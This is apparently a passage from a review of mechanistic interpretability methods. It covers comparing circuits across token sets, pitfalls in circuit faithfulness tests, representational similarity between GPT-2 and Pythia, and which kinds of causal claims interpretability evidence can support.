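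The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found with one set of tokens also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that internal representations from different sets were interchangeable. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

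These findings suggest caution when a suppressor appears in one circuit but not another. For example, the model may use a suppressor for both rare and common words even if a search finds it only in the circuit for rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on every condition before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

They also warn against a common circuit test that keeps all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. Keeping the rejected connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Suppose a circuit includes D because D activates another component, but leaves out D's connection to S. The test would keep that connection anyway, so the circuit's score would reflect suppression that the circuit doesn't include.

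Different circuits can still reflect a real difference between models. Sun and Toneva altered components outside the circuit, then compared the representations of GPT-2 and Pythia models during name completion. They scored how hard it was to tell the models apart, where 1 means their representations are indistinguishable. The average was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This result agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families, but doesn't show whether the difference involves suppression.

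In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that evidence usually identifies a set of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can't be told apart by looking at them or weighing them but can be with a magnet. Interchange interventions can't distinguish "S suppresses T" from "R promotes T", but evidence about weights or resting activity can.

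Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of claim:

- **Association:** T tends to be low when S is high.
- **Intervention:** ablating S raises T on the prompts tested.
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, T would have been silent without D.

Some researchers argue that evidence for one kind of claim doesn't justify the next kind, and that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic when D is an attention head, because we can rerun the same prompt with that head ablated. The argument is more convincing when D is a concept such as "the model recognises this name", since we may not know how to change that concept without changing anything else.

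Lin and Liu say that papers making causal claims should state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three did so partly.

They chose these papers deliberately, and only one person classified them, so we can't use the counts to estimate how common the problem is. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but this is weak evidence because the two people classifying them saw only basic information such as titles and abstracts. Lin and Liu's argument doesn't depend on these counts. The diagonal direction in the toy example scores 100%, but we can conclude that it is the suppressor only if we make an assumption about dormant circuits.
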